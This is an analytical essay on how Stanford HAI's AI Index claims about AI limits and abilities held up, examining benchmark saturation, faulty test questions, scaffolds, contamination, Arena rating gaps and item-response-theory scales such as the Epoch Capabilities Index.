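The 2023 edition was more reliable on planning. It said that capable language models "still struggle with reasoning", citing an experiment in which three models had to plan how to rearrange a set of blocks. None produced a correct plan more than 5% of the time. GPT-4 later managed about 34%, so the figure was soon out of date, but the conclusion held. In early 2025 the best model tested still solved only 23.6% of the block problems that needed at least 20 steps.

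### How long did the 2024 list of human advantages last?

The 2024 edition came out on April 15, 2024, according to NISO's *AI Index Report 2024 Reveals Accelerating Activity* (2024). The edition's first takeaway was that AI beat people on some tasks but still trailed them on "more complex tasks" such as competition mathematics, visual commonsense reasoning and planning. The World Economic Forum (2024) put the same list first in its summary and called these "complex cognitive tasks", but left out the scores, which would have shown how small some of the gaps were.

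The AI Index published in April 2024 listed the problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, as a human strength. AI had scored 84.3% on them, against a human baseline of 90%. In January 2025, nine months after publication, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97.9%. The baseline was also unusually high because it came from one person who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A doctoral student in computer science had scored about 40%, so AI was already better than most people at these problems when the report came out.

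In the visual commonsense reasoning test, a system answers a question about a picture and picks the right justification. AI scored 81.6 and people 85. The best AI score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous year, so another year at that pace would have put AI ahead. Stanford HAI wrote in 2025 that AI had since passed people on several of the tests where it had trailed them.

The 2024 AI Index said that AI trailed people at planning, citing GPT-4's score of 34% on a set of block-stacking problems. Stanford HAI gave no human score, but in the original study 39 of 50 people (78%) had produced a valid plan. About five months later, researchers reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard problems, which put AI ahead of people on the test Stanford HAI had used. AI had still not mastered planning, because o1-preview's score fell to 52.8% when the researchers disguised the names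 of the objects and actions without changing the logic.

All three statements were true in April 2024. Taken as predictions for the next year, the statement about mathematics was wrong and the one about planning was at best half right.

Another takeaway became outdated just as quickly. Stanford HAI reported that closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, beat open ones by a median of 24.2% across ten benchmarks, and noted that this mattered for policy on open models. Meta released its open Llama 3 model three days later. By the end of the year, the closed models' lead on MMLU had shrunk from 15.9 percentage points to 0.1.

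### Did complex reasoning remain a challenge after 2025?

The last takeaway of the 2025 edition, as worded in AIhub's *2025 AI Index Report* (2025), was "Complex reasoning remains a challenge." AI models did very well on Olympiad problems but still struggled with tests such as PlanBench, which includes the block problems. In the chapter on performance, Stanford HAI wrote more precisely that models could not "reliably solve problems for which provably correct solutions can be found", such as arithmetic and planning, especially when the problems were larger than those they were trained on.

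One year later that was still partly true. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a comparison of three language models with LAMA, a conventional planning program that searches through possible sequences of actions. Each attempted 45 problems in each of eight areas, or 360 in all. Adding up the results by area gives these totals:

| System | Standard wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
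| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini | 155 | 146 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA, a program built only for planning, but its score fell by about a quarter when the wording changed. "Cannot reliably solve" was still a fair description, though the standard was demanding, since LAMA itself failed on 156 problems.

The broader headline in 2025, that complex reasoning was a weakness, was a worse guide to what followed than the detailed version. In July 2025, three months after publication, Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold-medal score at the Olympiad, working in ordinary language and within the time limit. The previous year's silver-medal system had needed days of computation and experts to translate the problems. Within eighteen months, AI was solving long-open mathematical problems, which the headline gave readers little reason to expect.

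Two other limits on AI abilities stated in the same edition were already out of date when it was published on April 7, 2025 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index 2025*, 2025). The first was that AI systems solved "only 2%" of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. OpenAI had reported 25.2% for its o3 model in December 2024, a result that the same chapter includes some fifty pages later. Epoch AI later measured about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI released, still about five times the 2% figure.

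The second was a top score of 8.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in dozens of subjects. In early February OpenAI had reported 26.6% for its research agent, which could browse the web. Progress was slower than the test's creators forecast. They expected models to pass 50% by the end of 2025, and the 2026 edition gives 38.3%.

### Had China, open models and rival companies caught up by 2026?

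Three headline claims in the 2026 edition concern who is ahead. All of them rest mainly on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes, leaving out ties, is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Applying this to the ratings from March 2026 gives a clearer picture than the percentages that Stanford HAI uses.

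| Comparison | Lead in points | Leader's expected share of votes | Stanford HAI's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best US model over best Chinese model | 39 | 56% | "effectively closed" |
| Best closed model over best open model | 49 | 57% | "reopened" |
| First company over fourth company | 22 | 53% | "converging" |

The first two gaps are almost the same size, but Stanford HAI describes the gap between American and Chinese models as closed and the gap between open and closed models as reopened. It emphasized that the first was small compared with 2023 and that the second had grown from 7 points in August 2024. The American lead over China had also grown, from 5 points in February 2025 to 39, so that gap could also have been described as reopened.

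Stanford HAI expresses the American lead as 2.7%, which makes it look smaller than it is. Only differences between ratings affect the expected votes. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the expected votes would stay the same, but the lead would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%.

Measuring the gap in time is more useful than measuring it in rating points. The top rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the best Chinese model was about five months behind the best American one, and the best open model was between six and seven months behind the best closed one. Whether a five-month gap is "effectively closed" depends on the purpose. It makes little difference to a company choosing a chatbot, but it could matter a great deal to a government worried about a rival's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

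The claim about the United States and China looks too strong as of autumn 2026. The strongest publicly available models were all American, and the best open models, which were Chinese, were some months behind. But in October the State of AI Report graded its prediction that a Chinese lab would lead a major ranking as correct, so the gap was small enough to disappear at times.

The size of the gap also depended on the test, even in March. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 came first at answering questions about long credit agreements. On a test of building whole web applications, the Chinese model GLM 5.1 scored 31% and the best American model scored 58%. Chinese models had none of the fifteen highest scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

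The 2025 edition had already announced that the gap "closes", citing differences of 0.3 points on MMLU and 1.6 on MATH. But it also reported a much larger gap of 8.1 points on MMMU, a test that combines text with images. Chinese models had become serious competitors by 2025, but they did not go on to draw level and stay there.

The claim that the gap between open and closed models had reopened held up, since the best open models were still behind in the autumn. Stanford HAI understated the gap when it wrote that six of the top ten models on Arena were closed, because its own chart of the top fifteen contains no open models.

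In 2025 Stanford HAI wrote that open models "catch up", and a year later it wrote that their gap with closed models had been growing since OpenAI's o1-preview appeared in September 2024. But DeepSeek R1, an open model, was only 5 points behind the best American model in February 2025, so the lead grew, nearly vanished and grew again within about eighteen months. Because one strong release can reverse the trend, neither "catch up" nor "reopened" is a safe basis for predicting the next year.

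The claim that the leading companies were converging is the best supported of the three. The top four companies' ratings were 97 points apart in the 2025 edition and 22 points apart a year later. The two editions used different versions of the ratings, so the exact change is uncertain, but the direction is clear. Benaich still saw a three-way race in October 2026, which suggests that no company had pulled away.

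The convergence did not include Meta, which was 116 points behind the leader in the 2025 edition and 168 behind in the 2026 edition. Voters' preferences can also hide large differences in ability. On a set of Olympiad-style proofs created by Google researchers, Google's best system scored 91.9%, while the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 35.7% and 23.8%. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high rank on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

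### Do statements about limits age worse?

The AI Index's yearly statements about AI abilities were borne out, at least in this sample. The table covers fifteen statements about what AI could or couldn't do, most of them from the annual reports' lists of takeaways and highlights. "Poor guide" means that a statement was true when Stanford HAI published it but would soon have misled a reader.

| Edition | Statement, shortened | What happened | Verdict |
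|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits** | | | |
| 2017 | Each task needs its own AI system | Held for about five years | Aged well |
| 2023 | Language models struggle with complex planning | Still true of long plans in 2025 | Aged well |
| 2024 | AI trails people at competition mathematics | AI ahead after nine months | Poor guide |
| 2024 | AI trails people at planning | AI ahead on the standard test after five months | Poor guide |
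| 2025 | Complex reasoning remains a challenge | Olympiad gold after three months | Poor guide |
| 2025 | AI solves only 2% of FrontierMath | OpenAI had already reported 25.2% | Out of date on publication |
| 2025 | The top score on Humanity's Last Exam is 8.8% | OpenAI had already reported 26.6% | Out of date on publication |
| 2026 | AI is well below people at rigorous proofs | AI had already won Olympiad gold with written proofs | Out of date on publication |
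| **Abilities** | | | |
| 2023 | Single systems can do several kinds of task | Normal by 2025 | Aged well |
| 2024 | AI beats people on several benchmarks | Still ahead in 2026 | Aged well |
| 2024 | Leading models handle both images and text | Normal by 2025 | Aged well |
| 2024 | Agents "effectively tackle" tasks such as online shopping | Agents remained unreliable | Overstated from the start |
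| 2025 | AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever | 30-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam in a year | Aged well |
| 2025 | Longer reasoning improves results | Reasoning models tended to rank higher in 2026 | Aged well |
| 2025 | Agents match experts at a few programming tasks | Agents improved quickly on longer tasks | Aged well |

In 2026, Stanford HAI wrote that models "still perform well below humans" when asked for rigorous proofs. This was accurate for most models but not for the best ones, which readers of a report on the state of AI usually want to know about. The next page of the same chapter describes the gold medal Gemini Deep Think won by writing proofs, and also gives a score of 91.9% on Olympiad-style proofs.

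The count is rough. It leaves out visual commonsense reasoning, which Stanford HAI no longer covers, and the 2026 figures on reading clocks and on household robots, which are too recent to judge. Several of the limits also concern closely related skills. A different selection would change the totals but probably not reverse the result.

Statements about AI's limits would hold up worse than statements about its abilities even if Stanford HAI judged both equally well. AI developers rarely lose an ability once they have it, so a true statement that AI can do something tends to stay true, while a true statement that it can't becomes false as soon as one system succeeds. That happens sooner when AI improves faster.

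Statements about abilities are weak in a different way, because they may never have been true in the sense that readers understand. In 2024 Stanford HAI wrote that AI agents could "effectively tackle real-world tasks, such as online shopping and research assistance". Around that time, GPT-4 with plugins correctly answered only 15% of the questions on GAIA, a test for general assistants, while people answered 92%. Two years later agents still failed roughly one in three attempts on structured tests. Readers have reason to check whether a reported ability works outside the demonstration and when a reported limit was measured.

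Eight further statements compare groups of models or describe the pace of progress. The 2025 and 2026 claims that the leading companies were converging held up, as did the 2026 claim that the gap between closed and open models had reopened. The other five described the measurements accurately but were poor guides to what followed: the 2023 claim that gains were marginal, the 2024 claim that closed models had a large lead, the 2025 claim that open models had caught up, and the 2025 and 2026 claims that China had closed the gap. The verdicts on the 2026 claims are provisional because they rest on only eight months of evidence.

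Of the 23 statements, 11 described the present well and held up later, eight were true but misleading as a guide, three were already out of date when published, and one was overstated from the start.

### Is it fair to judge the Index as a forecast?

One defence of the Index is that it sets out to record the state of AI, not to predict it. Stanford HAI is open about the limits of its data. The 2025 edition gives mid-February as the date of its scores, and the 2026 edition warns that "subsequent model releases may have surpassed these benchmarks". On this view, listing a limit that models soon overcome is not an error, and the next edition can report the change. Stanford HAI did so in 2025, when it wrote that its statement about competition mathematics "no longer remains true".

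That defence works for the eight statements that were true but misleading, but not for the three that were out of date on publication, because a record should at least be correct when it appears.

The Index also includes some forecasting. In the opening letter of the 2023 edition, co-directors Jack Clark and Ray Perrault wrote that they hoped to highlight "what might await us in the future". One takeaway that year was an outright forecast: "Self-improving AI learning will accelerate AI progress." It had no date or measure, so nobody could have graded it two years later. Benaich's choice of AI building AI as a main story of 2026 suggests that the forecast was at least about the right subject.

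Stanford HAI also says the Index helps decision-makers act, and their decisions take effect later. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* introduced the next edition on April 13, 2026, so someone who picked up the 2025 edition just before then would have been using scores about fourteen months old. Words such as "still" and "remains" add to the problem because they make a limit on AI abilities sound stable.

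Stanford HAI could reduce this risk without forecasting by printing the previous year's gain next to each remaining gap. For visual commonsense reasoning in 2024, the gap was 3.4 points and the latest gain was 6.0 points. For planning, GPT-4 had scored 34%, up from about 7% for an earlier OpenAI model. Readers couldn't have told from these figures when AI would catch up, but they would have had reason not to treat the limits as lasting.

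## How does benchmark saturation distort comparisons between years?

Saturation distorts comparisons between years in two ways. As models approach the maximum score on a test, their gains look smaller than they are, and faulty questions or small changes in method have a larger effect on the results. Once researchers replace the test, the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Both problems affect the AI Index, and one headline number in the 2026 edition is a badly misleading measure of a year's progress.

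### Why do gains look smaller near the top?

When a model's benchmark score rises from 40% to 50%, its errors fall by a sixth, from 60 to 50 per 100 questions. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors, but on a chart it looks only half as large as the first rise.

On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, for example, the best score rose by 48.9 points in 2024, to 87.7%. It rose another 5.3 points in 2025, to 93%, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the 2026 Index's chapter on test scores. Errors fell by 80% in 2024 and by 43% in 2025, when they went from 12.3 to 7.0 per 100 questions. Progress on this test therefore slowed, but much less than the small point gain in 2025 suggests. Error counts are also an imperfect measure, because the last few questions may be much harder than the rest or have wrong answers in the key.

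Model rankings also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the fifteen best models all scored between 87% and 91.2% in early 2026. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 scored 89.3%, while its late-2025 model GPT-5.2 scored 87.4%. Someone comparing years on this test alone would conclude that OpenAI's models had got worse. But on the hardest FrontierMath problems, a version of GPT-5.2 raised the best score to 31.3%, from near 0%.

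### How many test questions are faulty?

Some benchmark questions have ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key, and some grading programs reject correct answers. If 5% of a test's questions are faulty, a perfect model scores about 95%. A model that goes from 90% to 95% on that test has removed all of its genuine errors, even though its measured error rate has only halved.

Stanford HAI warns of "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations". It says the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% on the high-school mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. These figures are almost certainly wrong, for two reasons.

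They come from Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, who were looking for the questions most likely to be faulty, not estimating how many there are. Their method relies on the idea that better models should do better on every valid question. It assumes the Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the ability of the model, θ, and the difficulty of the question, z:

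P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

If this holds, models that answer one question correctly should be more likely to answer any other correctly. A question is probably flawed if its results correlate negatively with the results on the rest. For GSM8K, the team compared 90 models on 997 questions. One question asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. The grading program accepted $7 but not $7.00, so it penalized models for using the same notation as the question.

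Reviewers then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine tests. Precision@50 is the share of those 50 that turned out to be faulty:

Precision@50 = confirmed faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious ÷ 50

On GSM8K, the reviewer confirmed 42 of the 50 questions, or 84%. Stanford HAI appears to have printed the counts as percentages. Its chart, labelled "Precision@50", includes 9%, 23% and 31%, which can't be shares of 50 questions because each question counts for 2%.

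The more serious mistake is to treat the result as a rate for the whole test. The method picked those 50 questions because they looked faulty, so precision@50 measures how good the method is at finding faulty questions. Readers can infer little about the other 947 questions, even from the correct figure of 84%.

Estimates for all of GSM8K are much lower. Truong and colleagues cite a figure of about 5%, although the labels they used mark 88 of the 997 questions (9%) as faulty. Their reviewer found 16 more, bringing the total to just over 10%. In a separate check of the first 100 questions, people judged about 30 to be faulty, but about 28 of those were grading problems, which better grading software would fix without changing the questions.

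Even a 5% fault rate matters when the best models are only a few points apart. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before an earlier team corrected the test, and second from the top afterwards. A chart of yearly progress based on the uncorrected scores would have shown a strong new model as a step backwards.

### What happens when a harder test replaces an old one?

When researchers replace a nearly saturated test with a harder one, scores fall even though no model has got worse. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research charity, announced such a change in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, whereas SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, all in Python.

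*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and 69.2%. A chart that switched from Verified to Pro would therefore show a drop of 15 to 19 points for the same model. The gap between the two models was also wider on Pro, the harder test, at 10.8 points instead of 6.4. Replacing MMLU with MMLU-Pro similarly widened the gap between two OpenAI models from one point to nine.

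Switching benchmarks can also exaggerate progress. *Vibe Coding* reports that scores on SWE-bench and its successor, SWE-bench Verified, climbed from 1.96% in October 2023 to 95.0% about thirty months later. The first score was on the original 2,294 tasks and the last was on Verified. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, explains that Verified leaves out tasks with ambiguous instructions or broken tests. Some of the climb therefore came from removing tasks that even a good programmer might have failed.

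The 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Index report FrontierMath scores that are not directly comparable. The best score was 2% in the 2025 edition and 31.3% in the 2026 edition, but the newer figure covers only Tier 4, a set of harder problems that Epoch AI added after the first score. Comparing the two figures therefore understates the progress.

A replacement benchmark can soon need replacing too. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a paper about faulty coding tests, already cites a paper from the same year called "SWE-Bench Pro Verified".

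### How much does the software around a model affect its score?

On coding and computer-use tests, a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, instructions and sometimes several attempts. The same model can score very differently with another scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists three results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified: 52.8% with a minimal scaffold, 63.2% with one that offered more tools, and 63.7% with the developer's own. The gap of 10.9 points between the lowest and highest results is larger than the 9.2-point rise in the best score during 2025, by Epoch AI's figures.

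*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested three models, including the Chinese model GLM 5.1, with seven scaffolds each. The same model's scores differed substantially between scaffolds, and one scaffold, Hermes Agent, had the highest average with all three.

But a developer's own scaffold doesn't always help. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of 53 engineering tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% with a plain scaffold, but 73.6% and 69.8% respectively with their developers' scaffolds. With so few tasks, the differences may be due to chance, but the results are evidence that the developers' scaffolds don't help much. The best models may now need less help from a scaffold than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in early 2025.

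*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, uses published results to show how nine successive downgrades to the setup could lower Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. The paper presents this extreme case as an illustration, not an experiment, but researchers have used setups similar to the weakest one.

Evaluation setups usually improve over time, so comparisons between years tend to attribute gains to the model that came partly from better software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a February 2026 upgrade of its scaffold, test environments and token limits raised scores significantly. Epoch AI retested key models and removed the older results from its default graph, which made the new scores comparable with each other but shortened the series.

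### Can models learn the test?

Test questions or their answers sometimes end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its tasks are real bugs from public software projects, and the fixes are public too.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Vibe Coding* reports that OpenAI had audited 138 problems, or 27.6% of the test. According to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI concluded that many of the problems models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the projects in training.

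Claude Fable 5's later score of 95.0% is hard to interpret for this reason. It failed only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 113 of the 138 that OpenAI audited. To pass a test that rejects some correct solutions, a model has to match details the task doesn't mention, which is easier if it has seen the original fix. The model may have inferred a project's habits from the rest of the code instead of remembering the fixes, but part of the rise from 80.9% to 95.0% may reflect familiarity with the projects.

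Some tests have the opposite fault and accept solutions that don't work. *Vibe Coding* cites an audit of the 30 best agents on SWE-bench in which about one in five "solved" tasks had an incorrect solution.

Developers can also tune a model to a leaderboard without training on any of its questions. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using special versions of its Llama 4 model to improve its rankings, and of possibly training on test data. Meta disputed this. Adaptation to Arena may also inflate yearly gains. In research that Stanford HAI cites, training on Arena-like data improved results on tests derived from Arena.

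Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public tests, although keeping the questions secret should help against contamination. Their sample had only four private tests, too few to rule out a benefit. Secrecy also doesn't stop developers from training models on similar questions.

### Did coding scores rise from 60% to nearly 100% in 2025?

The best raw score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 71.7% in late 2024 to 80.9% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The first takeaway of the 2026 AI Index gives figures of 60% and "near 100%", but these are shares of a human baseline, not raw scores.

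In its chapter on test scores, Stanford HAI gives a top raw score of 76.8%, for Claude Opus 4.5, while Epoch AI gives 80.9% for the same model. Stanford HAI's chart includes only results from one minimal scaffold, which is good practice for comparing models and probably explains the lower figure.

Stanford HAI doesn't give the human baseline where it presents these results, but it can be roughly estimated from the other figures. If "near 100%" means at least 95%, and the best raw score was between 76.8% and 80.9%, the baseline was between about 77% and 85%. Sixty percent of the baseline is then a raw score of about 46% to 51%.

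That starting point is much too low if the best result of 2024 counts. OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for o3 in December 2024, and Stanford HAI used it in the 2025 edition. On the 2026 edition's scale, that score would be between 84% and 93% of the human baseline. The rise over the year would have been at most 16 points rather than 40.

Stanford HAI may have left the result out because OpenAI had not yet released o3 to the public, but the same chapter uses o3's GPQA score of 87.7%, from the same announcement, as a result for 2024.

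It is also unclear what a human baseline means on this test. Programmers have already fixed every bug in it, so people as a group can solve all of them. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a human score of about 87% with 15 minutes per task, but nothing indicates that Stanford HAI used this figure.

METR (2026) applied a stricter standard by asking whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI solutions and 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of the human solutions the second time. METR therefore divided approval rates by this 68% human baseline, so an approval rate of 34% became a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the AI solutions scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the benchmark.

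Stanford HAI itself, and then others, soon dropped the words "human baseline" when repeating the claim. Its web page for the report, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), shortened the takeaway to "from 60% to near 100% in a single year". The blog post *The Stanford AI Index 2026 and Codex CLI* (2026) had "SWE-bench at 100%" in its title. In *Stanford AI Index 2026*, the software vendor Arahi AI wrote that coding benchmarks had "hit near-perfect scores".

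Some other versions were more careful. *Stanford AI Index 2026*, on the news site Doolpa, used the label "Coding benchmarks near 100%" but mentioned the human baseline in the sentence below it. The trade site AI Accelerator Institute kept the baseline in one article and dropped it in another. Three of the five articles gave readers no sign that the figure was relative to people, though these are small outlets and not a representative sample of the press.

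Taking "near 100%" literally was wrong for 2025 but almost right for the newest model. The fact-checking site Lenz quotes a leaderboard from April 15, 2026, two days after Stanford HAI introduced the edition, on which Claude Mythos Preview had a raw score of 93.9%.

### Was AI still behind people at using computers and understanding videos?

The 2026 edition says that AI was still behind people on two other tests, OSWorld and Video-MMMU. The claim about OSWorld was out of date when the edition appeared, and the claim about Video-MMMU was wrong.

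OSWorld has 369 everyday computer tasks, and computer science students completed about 72.4% of them. Stanford HAI gives AI's best score as 66.3%, "within 6 percentage points of human performance". Epoch AI's corrected figure for the end of 2025 is 72.6%, which puts AI ahead of the students by less than one task, effectively a tie. Arahi AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then scored 75.0% on a revised version of the test. Stanford HAI's report includes that model's March 2026 result on reading clocks, so the model was available before the report came out.

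The agents' failure rate of roughly one in three also looks less serious because the students, who set the human score, failed more than one task in four.

Video-MMMU tests models on questions about educational videos. Stanford HAI writes that "no model has reached the human baseline of 74.4%" as of 2025, and gives a best score of 66%, from the small model Keye-VL-1.5-8B. Its chart comes from the benchmark's own leaderboard, which had no results for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 or Claude 4. Google reported 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro at its launch in November 2025, about 13 points above the human baseline. Google may have run the test somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Stanford HAI mistook the top score on an out-of-date leaderboard for the best that any AI model could do.

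### How quickly do benchmarks become saturated?

Many benchmarks become saturated within two years, meaning that they no longer separate the best models. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-based benchmarks and found that 29 of them, or 48%, had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

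The team calculates saturation from the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

Saturation = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error, which measures how uncertain the gap is because the test has a limited number of questions. The result is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with this uncertainty, and the team counts 0.7 or more as high. This measure doesn't depend on human scores, and a test can count as saturated even if the best models fail most of it.

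The results depend heavily on how the team calculates the uncertainty. It treats a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so that very large tests don't dominate. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would then count as about 22. In the chart from early 2026, the best score was 76.8% and the fifth best was 72.8%:

- Counting 22 tasks: SE ≈ 13.0 points, R ≈ 0.31, saturation ≈ 0.91
- Counting all 500 tasks: SE ≈ 2.7 points, R ≈ 1.46, saturation ≈ 0.12

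The first result would put the test in the most saturated of the five groups, and the second would put it in the second-least saturated. Since the best score later rose to 95.0%, the second result probably described the test better. The team's check found that counting every question would leave only 18% of the tests in the same group, though their order would hardly change. The count of 29 saturated tests out of 60 is therefore a rough estimate, but the comparisons between types of test are more dependable. Older tests and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, and questions written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate.

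The study also covers a single point in time, so it doesn't measure how long each test lasted. Its sample favours popular tests, because most had to appear in at least five developers' reports. Tests that developers ignored may have lasted longer because nobody was trying to improve their scores on them.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose quickly, even though its makers designed it to stay hard. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set in early 2025. Stanford HAI put the best score for that year at 38.3%. By April 2026, Doolpa reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed 50%, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2.

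The error rate fell by a third in 2025 and by 58% in the first eleven months of 2026, although the gains in points were similar, at 30 and 36. Some of the later gain came from the setup, because Fable 5.2 could use tools and the models in the original paper could not.

At 74.2%, the exam may still separate the best models, but its makers have already released a refined version with 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). If the next annual reports switch to this version, readers could mistake the change of test for a slowdown in progress.

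## Can test scores from different years be put on one scale?

Scores from different years can be put on one scale if enough AI models have taken both the old tests and the new ones. Those models' results show how much harder the new tests are, which lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. A shared scale can track progress for longer than a single benchmark can, but only if people keep writing harder tests, because it can't distinguish between models that pass every test.

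### How does item response theory link two tests?

Item response theory comes from educational testing. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes it as a family of models that relate a trait nobody can observe, such as knowledge, to the answers people give. Its usual formula adds one term to the Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to find faulty questions:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

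As before, θ is ability, and b now stands for difficulty. The new term, a, is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a = 1 and a model's ability rises from 1 to 2. Its expected scores on two tests would change as follows:

| Test | Score at ability 1 | Score at ability 2 | Gain |
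|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −3) | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |
| Hard (b = 1) | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |

The improvement is the same in both rows, but anyone who saw only the easy test would think that little had changed.

To link two tests, researchers use the formula to work out ability and difficulty from scores. With a = 1, ability minus difficulty equals ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). In a hypothetical example, model X took only last year's test and scored 73%, model Z took only this year's test and scored 50%, and model Y took both, scoring 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one. If the old test's difficulty is set at 0, X has an ability of about 1 and Y of about 2. Y's 27% then puts the new test's difficulty at about 3, so Z, with 50%, also has an ability of about 3. Z is therefore about two units better than X, although its score is 23 points lower.

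In this example, the link between the two tests depends on Y alone. If Y's developer had trained it on some of the old questions, raising its score from 82% to 88%, Y's real ability would be 1.5, the new test's difficulty 2.5 and Z's ability 2.5. A six-point error in one score would have created a quarter of the apparent progress. With twenty shared models, such errors would partly cancel unless most of them were in the same direction. If no model had taken both tests, any difficulty for the new test would fit the data equally well.

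The models that took both tests also have to score well below the ceiling. The difference between scoring 98% and 99% corresponds to 0.7 units of ability, so one faulty question in a hundred can shift the whole link between the tests. Researchers therefore need to introduce the new test before the old one saturates.

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index for its own use, but its version is only weakly linked to the original. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, the internal and public results overlap so little that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the published ones.

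### What does the Epoch Capabilities Index show about the pace of progress?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same formula to whole benchmarks, using a model's average score in place of its chance of answering one question correctly. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded and co-wrote. The team collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then fitted each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

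The fit uses no release dates, so the upward trend in the results does not come from an assumption that models improve over time. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The units are arbitrary, and for the public index Epoch AI rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The index probably shows a change of speed that was not visible in single benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the best models' scores, the bend fell in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling the team had set as its threshold for an acceleration. The bend alone is weak evidence, however, because the method also reported a change of speed in simulated data that had none, 38% of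 the time on average.

Later data make it more convincing. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, including o1-preview. Other models gained only 6 points a year. Someone who followed only GPQA would have seen progress slow in 2025, because scores on that test were nearing the ceiling.

Progress may have accelerated a second time in 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Adding 14 points a year to GPT-5's 150 from August 2025 gives about 168 for November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was five or six months ahead of that trend. One model isn't enough to establish a new trend, and scores on the index are typically uncertain by a few points.

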